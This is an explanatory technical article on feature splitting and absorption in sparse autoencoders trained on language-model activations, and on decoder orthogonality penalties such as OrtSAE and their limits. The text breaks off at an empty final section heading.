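# Decoder orthogonality penalties against feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and their limits

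## What is feature splitting, and why do sparse autoencoders do it?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, to break those activations into parts that a person can interpret. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. But the dictionary often contains several overlapping directions for a concept that seems to need only one. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows. In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) proposed the best-known version of one remedy, a training penalty on the cosine similarity between dictionary directions. How much such a penalty can help depends on why splitting happens.

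Researchers use SAEs because single neurons are poor units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept gets its own direction in activation space, the directions overlap slightly, and only a few concepts are present at once. An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. Papers often use "feature" for both what the model represents and what the SAE finds. Here, a feature is a property that the studied model represents, and a latent is one unit of the SAE, which may or may not capture a feature.

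### The equations

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the SAE have $m$ latents, with $m$ much larger than $n$. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of latent activations $h$, and a decoder turns $h$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$h = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,h + b_{dec}$$

The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity, in the simplest case a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

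$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,S(h)$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a charge for activity, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 norm for $S$, which is the sum of the latents' activations. It serves as a stand-in for the quantity that matters more to a reader of the SAE, L0, the number of latents active on a token. A TopK SAE drops the L1 term and simply keeps the $K$ largest activations, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK, the usual baseline in this literature, keeps the $B \times K$ largest across a batch of $B$ tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others while the average stays at $K$.

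The encoder and decoder are separate matrices. Row $i$ of $W_{enc}$ determines when latent $i$ fires and how strongly, and column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires. The loss doesn't force the row and column to be similar, so a latent can add the direction for one feature while responding to a rather different pattern in the input.

Training could lower an L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction by shrinking every activation and lengthening every decoder column to compensate. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by holding each decoder column at length 1, a convention that matters for the arithmetic later.

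### Splitting, absorption and composition

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting after training dictionaries of several sizes on the same one-layer transformer. The dictionary with 512 latents had one that responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 16,384 latents had many, and the one with 4,096 had three: one fired mainly on letters in base64, another on digits, and the third on strings that decode to ASCII text. Together, these three seemed to cover what the single latent had covered. Latents in clusters like this had small angles between their decoder directions. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives a more familiar example, in which a "maths" latent in a narrow SAE splits into "algebra" and "geometry" latents in a wider one.

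Chanin and colleagues also identified a worse variant, which they named feature absorption. The general latent still looks correct on most inputs, but it fails to fire on some cases for no obvious reason. Korznikov and colleagues illustrate this with a latent for "starts with E" that fires on every such token except "elephant". An "elephant" latent fires there instead, and its decoder direction already includes the "starts with E" direction.

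Chanin and colleagues' most detailed case came from Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One latent tracked tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1), but it did not fire on "short". A latent specific to that word fired instead, and when the researchers switched it off, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect once they had removed the part of its direction that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, associated with the letter S. The cosine between the "short" latent's decoder direction and the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the general S latent's, but this modest overlap was enough for absorption because the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly.

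Feature composition is the merging of independent features into one latent for their combination. A common example is a "red square" latent that replaces separate "red" and "square" latents. Korznikov and colleagues trace the idea to *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, which disputes that SAEs recover a unique and complete list of atomic features. Chanin and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of a first, broke an "Einstein" latent into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

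In absorption, one feature implies the other, as every "elephant" token starts with E. Composition involves features that can occur separately, such as "red" and "square". Absorption also differs from ordinary splitting because it leaves a latent that no longer means what it appears to mean. After a clean split, someone who finds both the "algebra" and "geometry" latents can combine them to recover "maths". After absorption, the "starts with E" latent fails to fire on some tokens that start with E, and its best examples don't reveal this.

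The boundaries between these three are not sharp, though. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category, where the damaged latent stands for words that start with E and don't have a latent of their own. All three also leave latents whose decoder directions share a component, which is why a penalty on cosine similarity might help.

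### Why sparsity rewards it

Suppose a child feature $c$ never occurs without a parent feature $p$, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". If both are unit vectors at right angles, each present at strength 1, an input with both is $x = p + c$. The figures in the table are a worked illustration, not a published result.

| When parent and child are both present | Separate latents for $p$ and $c$ | Child latent along $p + c$ |
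|---|---|---|
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Total activation (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine between the two decoder directions | 0 | 0.71 |

With separate latents, both fire at 1. In the other arrangement, the child's latent has the unit-length decoder direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and fires at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. This still reconstructs $p + c$ exactly, with half the L0 and about 30% less L1.

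The saving only appears if the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present. An encoder row equal to $p - c$ achieves this, giving an activation of 1 on an input of $p$ alone and 0 on $p + c$. The parent's decoder column is still exactly $p$, so inspecting only the decoder would not reveal that the latent fails to activate on $p + c$.

Chanin and colleagues turned this reasoning into a proof. They introduced a dial $\delta$ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), and gave the two latents these weights:

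- parent latent: encoder row $p - \delta c$, decoder column $p$
- child latent: encoder row $c$, decoder column $c + \delta p$

On an input of $p$ alone, the parent latent fires at 1 and the child latent at 0. On $p + c$, the parent latent fires at $1 - \delta$ and the child latent at 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + (c + \delta p) = p + c$. The error is zero for every value of $\delta$. If $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the expected sparsity loss from the two latents is

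$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

This falls at rate $p_{11}$ as $\delta$ rises. As long as the child ever occurs, more absorption means a lower loss.

The child's decoder column in this proof does not have length 1, so L1 on a joint input drops from 2 to 1 instead of to 1.41. The conclusion still holds if the column is rescaled to length 1. The total activation on a joint input is then $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which still decreases throughout, from 2 to 1.41.

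The proof covers only one family of weights and does not show that training reaches them, so Chanin and colleagues also ran an experiment. They built synthetic data from four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million samples. The first feature occurred in 25% of samples and the others in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them exactly, one latent per feature. When the second feature occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs containing both, and the second latent's decoder direction became a mixture of the two features. A small reduction in the expected L1 of the two latents, from 0.30 to 0.25 by the formula above, drives this change.

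Real features are less regular than this, which makes absorption partial. When the parent's strength varied slightly between samples, the parent latent still fired on joint inputs, but at about a fifth of its normal activation, and it did not fire when the parent was weak. When the child sometimes occurred without the parent, the parent latent fired at 0.67 on joint inputs.

Replacing the L1 term does not remove the incentive. A TopK SAE can activate only a fixed number of latents, so when one latent replaces two, the SAE can activate another to represent something else, which improves the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on a slightly larger synthetic problem and found the same pattern.

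The same arithmetic applies to clean splitting. Suppose every maths token concerns either algebra or geometry. With separate latents for "maths", "algebra" and "geometry", two are active on every such token. If one latent instead points along maths-plus-algebra and another along maths-plus-geometry, only one is active on each token, and the "maths" latent is no longer needed. If the three underlying directions are orthogonal, the two remaining latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

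Composition works a little differently, because red and square also occur separately, so their combination needs an additional latent. That latent may take the place of one for a rare feature, as Till (2024) pointed out in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*. An autoencoder might have three latents for three features, two of which are common and often occur together while the third is rare. Training can lower the loss by giving one latent to each common feature and the last to their combination. This leaves the rare feature without a latent, but if it is rare enough, the added reconstruction error is smaller than the reduction in the sparsity penalty.

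Dorrell has since made the point more generally, for an idealised problem with an L1 penalty and an unrestricted encoder. In an optimal dictionary, no latent fires only when another is active. If a parent and a child each have their own latent, they violate this condition whatever the angle between their directions, unless the directions coincide. Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE trained on GPT-2 small and found no violations, which suggests that training removes such nested pairs in practice.

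The same analysis implies that splitting has no natural stopping point. If two latents fire on a data point, a single latent whose decoder direction points at it can reproduce it with less total activation, as in the table. In a wide enough dictionary, the optimum has one latent for every data point, or for every group of points that lie in the same direction from the decoder's bias.

### Fault or detail?

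Feature splitting causes two problems for people who use SAEs. First, the category they are interested in may have no latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" latent that splits into commas, full stops and question marks, although the model may use the general category. Second, when a researcher trains a larger dictionary to find rarer concepts, the added latents may be wasted on narrower versions of the old ones. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports this for transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate a layer's computation. The larger transcoders split existing features and did not find new ones.

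Absorption is more harmful than ordinary splitting because it makes a latent unreliable as a detector. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They worry most that someone will rely on a latent to flag bias or deception without knowing which cases it misses. They are less concerned about ordinary splitting. Separate latents for uppercase and lowercase L are easy to identify, and for some purposes the pair is more useful than a single "starts with L" latent.

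Bricken and colleagues argued that the finer latents are closer to the model's true features. They conjectured that the model has a very large set of specific features packed into tight clusters, and that a small dictionary summarizes them. Their evidence is that the finer latents differ in what they predict as well as in when they fire. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of generic continuations such as "denominator" and "theorem", while the machine-learning latent that split from it raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier". The base64 latent for digits gave low weight to another digit coming next, as expected, since the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. That split follows a real regularity in the data that nobody had been looking for.

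Till interprets the same clusters as a by-product of the sparsity term. If the model has one feature for "the" and another for mathematical prose, an SAE can reduce its total activation by using a single latent for the pair, and a wider SAE has room for rarer combinations such as "the" in topology. The difference in predictions doesn't show which interpretation is right, because a latent that adds two real features would also promote words that suit both. A commenter on Till's post thought too much splitting was better than too little in any case, since researchers can still trace a model's computation when some features are split more finely than necessary.

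More recent work has not settled the dispute. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* supports the optimists. In two embedding models, SAEs of increasing size recovered a growing set of stable features, including features at each level of a hierarchy. Dorrell's result supports the opposite view, at least for L1 training. If the objective splits hierarchies regardless of what the model represents, then a split is weak evidence about the model. A causal test would be more informative, for instance one showing that the narrower latents play different roles in the model's computation. The September 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* discusses a reported case of splitting in GPT-2 small and found no study that had established such a difference for it.

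## How does a penalty on decoder similarity work?

Adding a penalty to the training loss can reduce overlap between decoder directions. Till proposed this in 2024, in the same post that explained how a latent for a combination can displace a rare feature. The penalty was the sum of the absolute cosine similarities between all pairs of latents' directions. Till favoured using decoder columns as the directions because an encoder row has to compensate for interference from other features, so it may not point along the feature its latent detects.

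The penalty would also test the assumption that a model's features are nearly orthogonal to each other. If they are, an SAE with the penalty should reconstruct activations almost as well as one without it, and should find features that the other SAE missed because some of its latents represented combinations of features instead. If they aren't, reconstruction should get much worse. Till expected the penalty's weight to need tuning, since a high weight could keep the SAE from learning true features that are somewhat aligned, and a low one would still allow overlapping combinations.

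A commenter on the post ran a rough first trial on the MLP output of a one-layer model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents, 16 for each dimension of that output. Unlike Till's penalty, this one added the mean cosine, the mean of the latents' largest cosines, and the largest cosine anywhere in the dictionary. With the penalty, the reconstruction score fell about 2%, from 0.846 to 0.828, even though L0, the average number of active latents per token, rose from about 17 to about 18. The small drop was encouraging, but the trial compared only two runs and did not measure whether latents for combinations had become less common.

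Another commenter checked whether latents overlap more than they would by chance. In an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, each latent's nearest neighbour was much closer than it would be among random directions. The same was true of the tenth and hundredth nearest neighbours, so the overlap extended well beyond isolated pairs.

Till's formula has two weaknesses in a large dictionary. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, so 65,536 latents make about 2.1 billion pairs. Most pairs also overlap slightly by chance. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the mean absolute cosine is about 0.017 and the sum over all pairs is about 36 million. If every latent then gained a partner at a cosine of 0.71, the sum would rise by less than 0.1%. (These figures, and the later ones for a dictionary of this size, are direct calculations rather than published results unless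 a source is named.) Commenters on the post suggested ways to address both problems, such as comparing each latent only with its closest neighbour and penalizing high cosines disproportionately more.

### The OrtSAE loss

Korznikov and colleagues built both ideas into OrtSAE, which is a BatchTopK SAE with one more term in its loss. If $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$, and $C_1, \dots, C_K$ are $K$ random groups of latents, called chunks, the term is

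$$L_{orth} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\; j \neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Each training step computes it as follows:

1. Shuffle the latents and divide them into equal chunks. The main experiments had 65,536 latents in 8 chunks of 8,192.
2. Within each chunk, compute the cosine between every two decoder columns.
3. For each latent, keep only the largest of its cosines.
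4. Square that number.
5. Average the squares within each chunk, then average the results over the chunks.

For example, a single chunk might contain four latents, two of which have a cosine of 0.71 with each other, while every other pair is at right angles. The four latents' largest cosines with another latent are then 0.71, 0.71, 0 and 0. The squares are about 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and the penalty is their mean, about 0.25.

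The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda S(h) + \alpha L_{aux} + \gamma L_{orth}$$

The first two terms are the same as before, though BatchTopK makes the sparsity penalty unnecessary. The third term, with weight $\alpha = 1/32$, helps revive latents that have stopped firing. Korznikov and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.25. Since no cosine exceeds 1, the orthogonality penalty can add at most 0.25 to the loss.

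Making a decoder column longer or shorter does not change its cosine with other columns, so the penalty can fall only if columns change direction. The formula does not include the encoder's weights or the latents' activations, so the penalty has the same value whatever text the model is processing.

Taking only each latent's maximum cosine with another latent solves the problem of chance overlap in Till's sum. Among random directions, the average squared nearest-neighbour cosine is below 0.01. If every latent had a partner with a cosine of 0.71, the average would be 0.5, more than fifty times as high. Squaring gives close pairs disproportionate weight, so a latent with a cosine of 0.6 to its nearest neighbour adds four times as much as one with a cosine of 0.3.

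Using the maximum also has a drawback, because it pushes a latent with ten close neighbours in its chunk away from only the closest one. Turning away from that neighbour may bring the latent nearer to another, which the penalty targets at a later step.

### Why turning the columns might help

Korznikov and colleagues base their argument on the geometry of combined features. A "red square" latent contains part of the "red" direction and part of the "square" direction, so its decoder column is closer to each of them than they are to each other. If the two directions are orthogonal and contribute equally, its cosine similarity with each is 0.71. Absorption raises cosine similarity in a similar way. If high cosine similarity comes from mixing features, then a penalty on it indirectly penalizes mixing.

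*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) gives some support for the first half of that argument. In its experiments on synthetic data with known features, BatchTopK SAEs with the wrong L0 learned latents that mixed correlated features. The average absolute cosine between decoder columns was lowest when L0 matched the true number of active features, so overlap is a useful symptom of mixing. But these results don't show that forcing the overlap down removes the mixing, because the SAEs with the correct L0 reached low cosines by learning the right features, without any penalty on their geometry.

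The parent-and-child example from the previous section shows how a penalty on decoder similarity could reduce absorption. At absorption level $\delta$, the child latent's decoder column points along $c + \delta p$, so its cosine similarity with the parent's column is $\delta/\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. The table shows the two latents on an input that contains both features. Its figures are calculated from the example, with every decoder column scaled to length 1.

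| Absorption $\delta$ | Cosine between the columns | Squared cosine | Parent latent's activation for exact reconstruction | Total activation (L1) | Smallest error if the parent latent stays off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.75 | 1.78 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1 |

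An ordinary SAE tends towards the top row, where one latent is enough. The penalty is largest for that row and zero for the bottom one, so it turns the child's decoder column away from $p$ and towards $c$. The child latent then supplies less of $p$. If the parent latent stays off, the reconstruction is missing part of $p$, and training to reduce that error pushes the encoder towards switching the parent latent on again. The penalty itself only turns the decoder column, so repairing absorption also depends on the reconstruction error.

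In the second stage, activating the parent latent reduces the error only slightly at first. When the cosine has fallen from 0.71 to 0.60, the squared error with the parent off is only 0.04, on an input with a squared length of 2. A BatchTopK SAE would have to use one of its limited active latents to remove that error, and using it elsewhere may well reduce the total error more. By the time the cosine reaches 0.24, the error has grown to 0.53, so there is much more to gain from activating the parent.

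In an SAE with an L1 term, the penalty would also leave a little absorption. Near $\delta = 0$, the reduction in L1 grows in proportion to $\delta$, while the squared cosine grows in proportion to $\delta^2$. However large $\gamma$ is, the reduction exceeds the penalty when $\delta$ is small enough, so the total loss is lowest with some absorption.

The strength of the push also depends on how similar the columns already are. For two columns of length 1 with cosine $s$, the gradient of $s^2$ has length

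$$2s\sqrt{1 - s^2}$$

for each column, and following it downhill turns the column directly away from its neighbour. This is zero at right angles, largest at $s = 0.71$, and zero again when the columns are identical. Full absorption in the example happens to sit exactly where the push is strongest. Two near-duplicates at a cosine of 0.99 incur almost the maximum charge, but the push that separates them is only 28% as strong as at 0.71. For exact duplicates, the reconstruction term would have to make the first move.

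The gradient acts on both the parent's and the child's columns. In the example, the reconstruction error largely keeps the parent's column fixed, because $p$ often occurs by itself and any other direction would reconstruct it badly. The child never occurs by itself, so turning its column increases the reconstruction error less.

Composition is a harder case. Suppose the dictionary has latents for "red", "square" and "red square". If the third column turns away from "red" while staying between the other two, it gets closer to "square". Its squared cosines with the two always add up to 1, so the penalty, averaged over many random chunks, is almost the same wherever the column lies between them. To lower the penalty, the column has to turn towards something that is neither red nor square, which makes it worse at reconstructing red squares. In the absorption example, the child's column could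 turn to $c$, a direction no other latent occupied. Here the penalty discourages the combination latent, but its column has no obvious better direction nearby.

### What the chunks do

Chunking the latents saves computation. Comparing all 65,536 with each other would produce a table of about 4.3 billion cosines, counting each pair twice, or 17 gigabytes of 32-bit numbers. The table for one chunk is 0.27 gigabytes. If the chunk size stays fixed, each latent is compared with 8,191 others however large the dictionary is, so the work grows in proportion to the number of latents.

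Chunking leaves most pairs of latents unchecked at any given step. Two given latents share one of the eight chunks with probability $8191/65535$, or about one time in eight. Because the latents are reshuffled at every step, the chance that the two have shared a chunk at least once reaches 93% after 20 steps. Korznikov and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens in batches of 2,048, which makes about 244,000 steps if the batch size counts tokens. Each pair would then share a chunk about 30,000 times. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the same shortcut in *C²R*, both for their own penalty and for the OrtSAE baseline, and justify it with the same reasoning about repeated shuffles.

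On average, the penalty still pushes an isolated pair apart only about an eighth as strongly as a full comparison would. When the two latents are in different chunks, the penalty instead acts on each one's nearest neighbour in its own chunk, which is less similar. Large clusters are penalised more consistently, since a latent with eight close neighbours shares a chunk with at least one of them in about 66% of steps.

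Korznikov and colleagues varied the number of chunks from 4 to 64 while keeping the dictionary size fixed. The mean nearest-neighbour cosine rose from about 0.10 to 0.20, and the absorption rate rose from about 0.15 to 0.20. Both stayed below the levels for ordinary SAEs. These increases are expected because two latents share a chunk less often when there are more chunks. With 64 chunks, they do so only about once in 64 steps.

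By the same arithmetic, the penalty may be weaker in much larger dictionaries. With 8,192 latents per chunk, a dictionary of about a million latents would have 128 chunks, so a given pair would share a chunk about once every 128 steps. But splitting gets worse as dictionaries grow, so each latent might have more close neighbours, and the penalty might apply to one of them about as often as before. The published experiments stop at 65,536 latents, so they don't show whether the penalty weakens beyond that size.

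To save more computation, the training code can compute the penalty only on every fifth step and multiply $\gamma$ by 5, to 1.25, so that the average weight stays the same. The effect could still differ, because the AdamW optimiser used in these experiments rescales each update according to the recent size of the gradient. Korznikov and colleagues report results within 1–2% of the original version, and Jin and colleagues used the every-fifth-step version for all their OrtSAE runs.

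### How far apart the directions can get

The penalty cannot reach zero in a large dictionary, because a space can have only as many directions at right angles to one another as it has dimensions. The experiments used activations from Gemma-2-2B, which have 2,304 dimensions, and a dictionary of 65,536 latents, or about 28 per dimension.

The Welch bound says how much overlap is unavoidable. For $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions, with $m$ larger than $n$, the largest absolute cosine between any two is at least

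$$\sqrt{\frac{m - n}{n(m - 1)}}$$

The squared cosines between all pairs of decoder directions have a minimum total, and therefore a minimum average, and the largest cannot be below the average. For 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions, this means the largest absolute cosine must be at least 0.0205. There may not be an arrangement of that many directions that reaches this bound.

Random directions are a more practical reference point. The cosine between two of them typically has a magnitude of about $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or 0.021. But a latent's nearest neighbour has the largest of 65,535 such cosines, which is expected to be about 0.09. Within a chunk of 8,192 latents, the expected largest cosine is about 0.08 because there are fewer candidates.

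On layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues measured a mean nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.112 for OrtSAE, against 0.354 for BatchTopK. The penalty brought the dictionary most of the way down to the level of random directions. Further separation is possible in principle, because directions can be spaced more evenly than they would be at random. The first trial under Till's post may have come close to that limit for some latents. Its cosines had peaks near 0.3 and 0.05, and someone replied that the lower peak might be the minimum for that many directions. The Welch bound for 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions is 0.043, which is consistent with this guess but doesn't confirm it.

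A cosine near 0.1 is weak evidence about whether two latents share a concept. The "short" latent that Chanin and colleagues studied had absorbed "starts with S", yet its cosine with their probe was only 0.12. Once squared, a cosine of 0.12 adds 0.014 to the average, compared with 0.5 for full absorption in the worked example. The comparison is imperfect because the probe's direction differs from the general S latent's decoder column. But if real absorption often looks like this, the parent may not be the child's nearest neighbour, and the penalty would then push the child away from some other latent. Korznikov and colleagues report much less absorption with the penalty, so it evidently pushes many of the relevant latents apart or changes the dictionary in some other way that helps.

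### Opposed directions and rare latents

The OrtSAE formula takes the maximum over signed cosines, so a cosine of −0.9 between two latents adds nothing to the penalty as long as each has some neighbour with a positive cosine. In practice, every latent has such a neighbour. At most 4,608 directions in 2,304 dimensions can have no positive cosines among them, and even a single chunk contains more latents than that.

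Leaving opposed directions unpenalized makes sense because an SAE may need them. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so it can add its direction to the reconstruction but never subtract it. If a feature runs along an axis with two meaningful ends, the SAE needs a separate latent for each end, with decoder columns pointing in opposite directions. Jin and colleagues, who also penalize only positive cosines, add that splitting and absorption imply positive similarity between the latents involved. Till's use of absolute values would have discouraged opposed pairs, as does the sum of squared products over all pairs in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026).

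More seriously, the formula ignores how often a latent fires, giving the same weight to one that fires on every page and one that fires once in a million tokens. In an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70, the average latent fires on about two tokens in a batch of 2,048. A latent that fires once in a million tokens is active in roughly one batch out of 490. The reconstruction error can correct its decoder column only in that batch, while the penalty applies to it in every batch.

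The parent-and-child example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that the parent latent stays off when both features are present. Let $a$ be the weight of those inputs in the reconstruction loss, which is their frequency times the squared strength of the features, and let $\kappa$ be the weight of this pair's squared cosine in the penalty. With the parent's column fixed, the total loss is lowest when the cosine between the two columns is

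$$\sin\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\arctan\frac{2a}{\kappa}\right)$$

If $a$ is ten times $\kappa$, the cosine is 0.69, close to the 0.71 of full absorption. If $a$ is a tenth of $\kappa$, the cosine is 0.10. The penalty therefore barely moves the decoder direction of a frequent child latent, but makes the direction of one a hundred times rarer nearly orthogonal to the parent's. Reconstruction also suffers for the rarer latent, with an error of 0.80 on each input that contains both features, unless the parent latent turns back on.

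Jin and colleagues make the related criticism that a uniform penalty can push a rare or newly started latent away from a valid direction before it has settled there, so their penalty grows with the latents' activations. Commenters on Till's post had considered the simpler option of applying the penalty only to latents that are currently active. One of them pointed out that this rule must still allow an inactive neighbour to move. Otherwise, a latent that almost never fires could keep its decoder column right beside that of a useful latent, and only the useful latent would have to turn away.

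## What other penalties act on the dictionary's geometry?

OrtSAE penalises each decoder column's overlap with only its nearest neighbour. Other researchers have penalised the overlap between every pair of columns, between one latent's encoder row and another's decoder column, or among only latents that respond to the same input. All of these penalties borrow from dictionary learning, an older field that also represents signals as sums of a few elements from a large dictionary. A central result in that field is that a signal has only one sparse description if the elements overlap little enough.

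### The recovery theorem

The coherence of a dictionary, written $\mu$, is the largest absolute cosine between any two of its elements. *Superposition Without Interference?* restates a theorem by Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2005) about activations that are exact sums of at most $K$ columns. If every column has length 1 and

$$K < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

then no other combination of $K$ or fewer columns produces the same activation.

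If two different codes gave the same activation, their difference would give a combination of at most $2K$ columns, with nonzero coefficients, that sums to zero. In the matrix of dot products between those columns, each diagonal entry is 1, and the absolute values of the other entries in any row sum to at most $(2K-1)\mu$, which the condition makes less than 1. Gershgorin's circle theorem then implies that the columns are linearly independent, so no such combination exists.

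Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) write the same condition as $\mu < 1/(2K-1)$ in *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*. They also prove that when it holds, minimising the L1 norm finds the one correct code.

SAEs of the usual size are far from meeting this condition. An L0 of 70 requires a coherence below 1/139, or 0.0072. The Welch bound for 65,536 directions in 2,304 dimensions is 0.0205, so no dictionary of that size can meet it. The bound would allow the required coherence only if the activations had at least about 14,900 dimensions. The table shows how many active latents the theorem could cover at different coherences. The last two rows use the mean nearest-neighbour cosines that Korznikov and colleagues measured, which are lower bounds on the coherence.

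| Dictionary of 65,536 columns in 2,304 dimensions | Coherence | Largest $K$ covered |
|---|---|---|
| Welch bound | at least 0.0205 | at most 24 |
| Random directions | about 0.13 | 4 |
| OrtSAE | at least 0.112 | at most 4 |
| BatchTopK | at least 0.354 | 1 |

The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and one pair of columns that are too closely aligned is enough to violate it. For exact sums, a unique code at $K = 70$ only requires every set of 140 columns to be linearly independent, which is true of random directions. But SAEs reconstruct activations only approximately, so if some columns are nearly dependent, two different codes can fit an activation about equally well.

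Hu and colleagues therefore use a softer test, which replaces the largest cosine and the largest $K$ with quantiles and finds the highest quantile at which the condition still holds. Existing SAE features reached 68.2% on average across the layers of three language models, and neurons reached 0.5%. These figures use an inner product that adjusts for the covariance of the activations, so they aren't comparable with the ordinary cosines in the table. Hu and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations for named subjects, such as people and places. These SAEs reached 99.85% without an orthogonality penalty, but on data much narrower than ordinary text.

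### Every pair of columns

The penalty in *Superposition Without Interference?* adds up the squared dot products of all pairs of decoder columns:

$$\lambda \sum_{i<j} \left(d_i^\top d_j\right)^2$$

For columns of length 1, these are squared cosines. Unlike OrtSAE's penalty, the sum penalizes a latent for all its close neighbours at once, and it also penalizes opposed directions. If the columns can change length, training can lower the sum by shrinking or rotating them.

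The motivation comes from interventions. Changing latent $j$ by $\delta$ moves the activation by $\delta d_j$. If later layers read latent $k$ by projecting onto its decoder column, they see a change of $\delta\, d_k^\top d_j$ in a latent that nobody meant to touch. The squared spillover from latent $j$ is then

$$\delta^2 \sum_{k \neq j} \left(d_k^\top d_j\right)^2$$

and the paper's main theorem uses the average of this sum in an upper bound on how far an intervention's effect departs from the ideal one. Many small overlaps can matter here as much as one large overlap, so it makes sense to count them all.

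Minimizing the sum of squared cosines does not necessarily remove duplicate columns, which is a serious weakness in a remedy for splitting. For four columns in a plane, the minimum sum is 2. Four evenly spaced columns, with 45 degrees between neighbouring lines, reach this minimum, but so do two pairs of exact duplicates at right angles. In higher dimensions too, when there are more columns than dimensions, the sum is lowest whenever the columns cover all directions evenly, and a dictionary can do that while containing every column twice.

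Most of the sum of squared cosines also comes from chance overlap, as in Till's sum of absolute cosines. Among 65,536 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, giving every latent a partner at a cosine of 0.71 would raise the sum of squares by less than 2%.

The experiments started from an existing TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and a $K$ of 20, attached to the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The researchers fine-tuned it on maths problems with three strengths of penalty and with none. They then froze the decoder, routed the model's activations through the SAE, and fine-tuned the model and the encoder, whereas the OrtSAE experiments left the language model unchanged. Better interventions could therefore come from the model adapting to the new dictionary rather than from the dictionary matching the original model's features more closely.

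Each step applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents to save computation. A given pair of latents was sampled together about once in 4,100 steps, compared with once in eight for OrtSAE's chunks. If each step processed four examples on each of the four GPUs, the run had about 23,000 steps, and a typical pair was sampled about six times. Even so, the measured overlap fell steadily as the penalty grew.

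The main test swapped one man's name for another in 30 word problems. The researchers found latents for 12 first names, switched off the latent for the name in the problem, and switched on one of the others, giving 3,960 combinations. All the models almost always dropped the old name. The new name appeared in the solution 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% with the strongest penalty, while accuracy on the maths did not change significantly. In one example, the researchers replaced the "Mike" latent with one for aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" but still got the right answer.

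Name insertion also improved on a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, but other measures of spillover were less consistent. The proportion of the original solution's tokens that reappeared in the same order after a name swap was 0.763 without the penalty and 0.773 with the strongest one, but the confidence intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence of an improvement. The two weaker penalties lowered the proportion to 0.746 and 0.730. The pattern of active latents was also disturbed more with the weaker penalties than with no penalty, and slightly less with the strongest.

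The experiments did not measure splitting or absorption. The name latents kept the same positions in the dictionary at every penalty strength, which the researchers interpret to mean that the penalty changes the angles between latents but not the concepts they encode. That helps someone who wants cleaner interventions, but a split concept would presumably stay split. With the strongest penalty, the SAE also used only about two thirds as many latents as before.

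### Encoder rows against decoder columns

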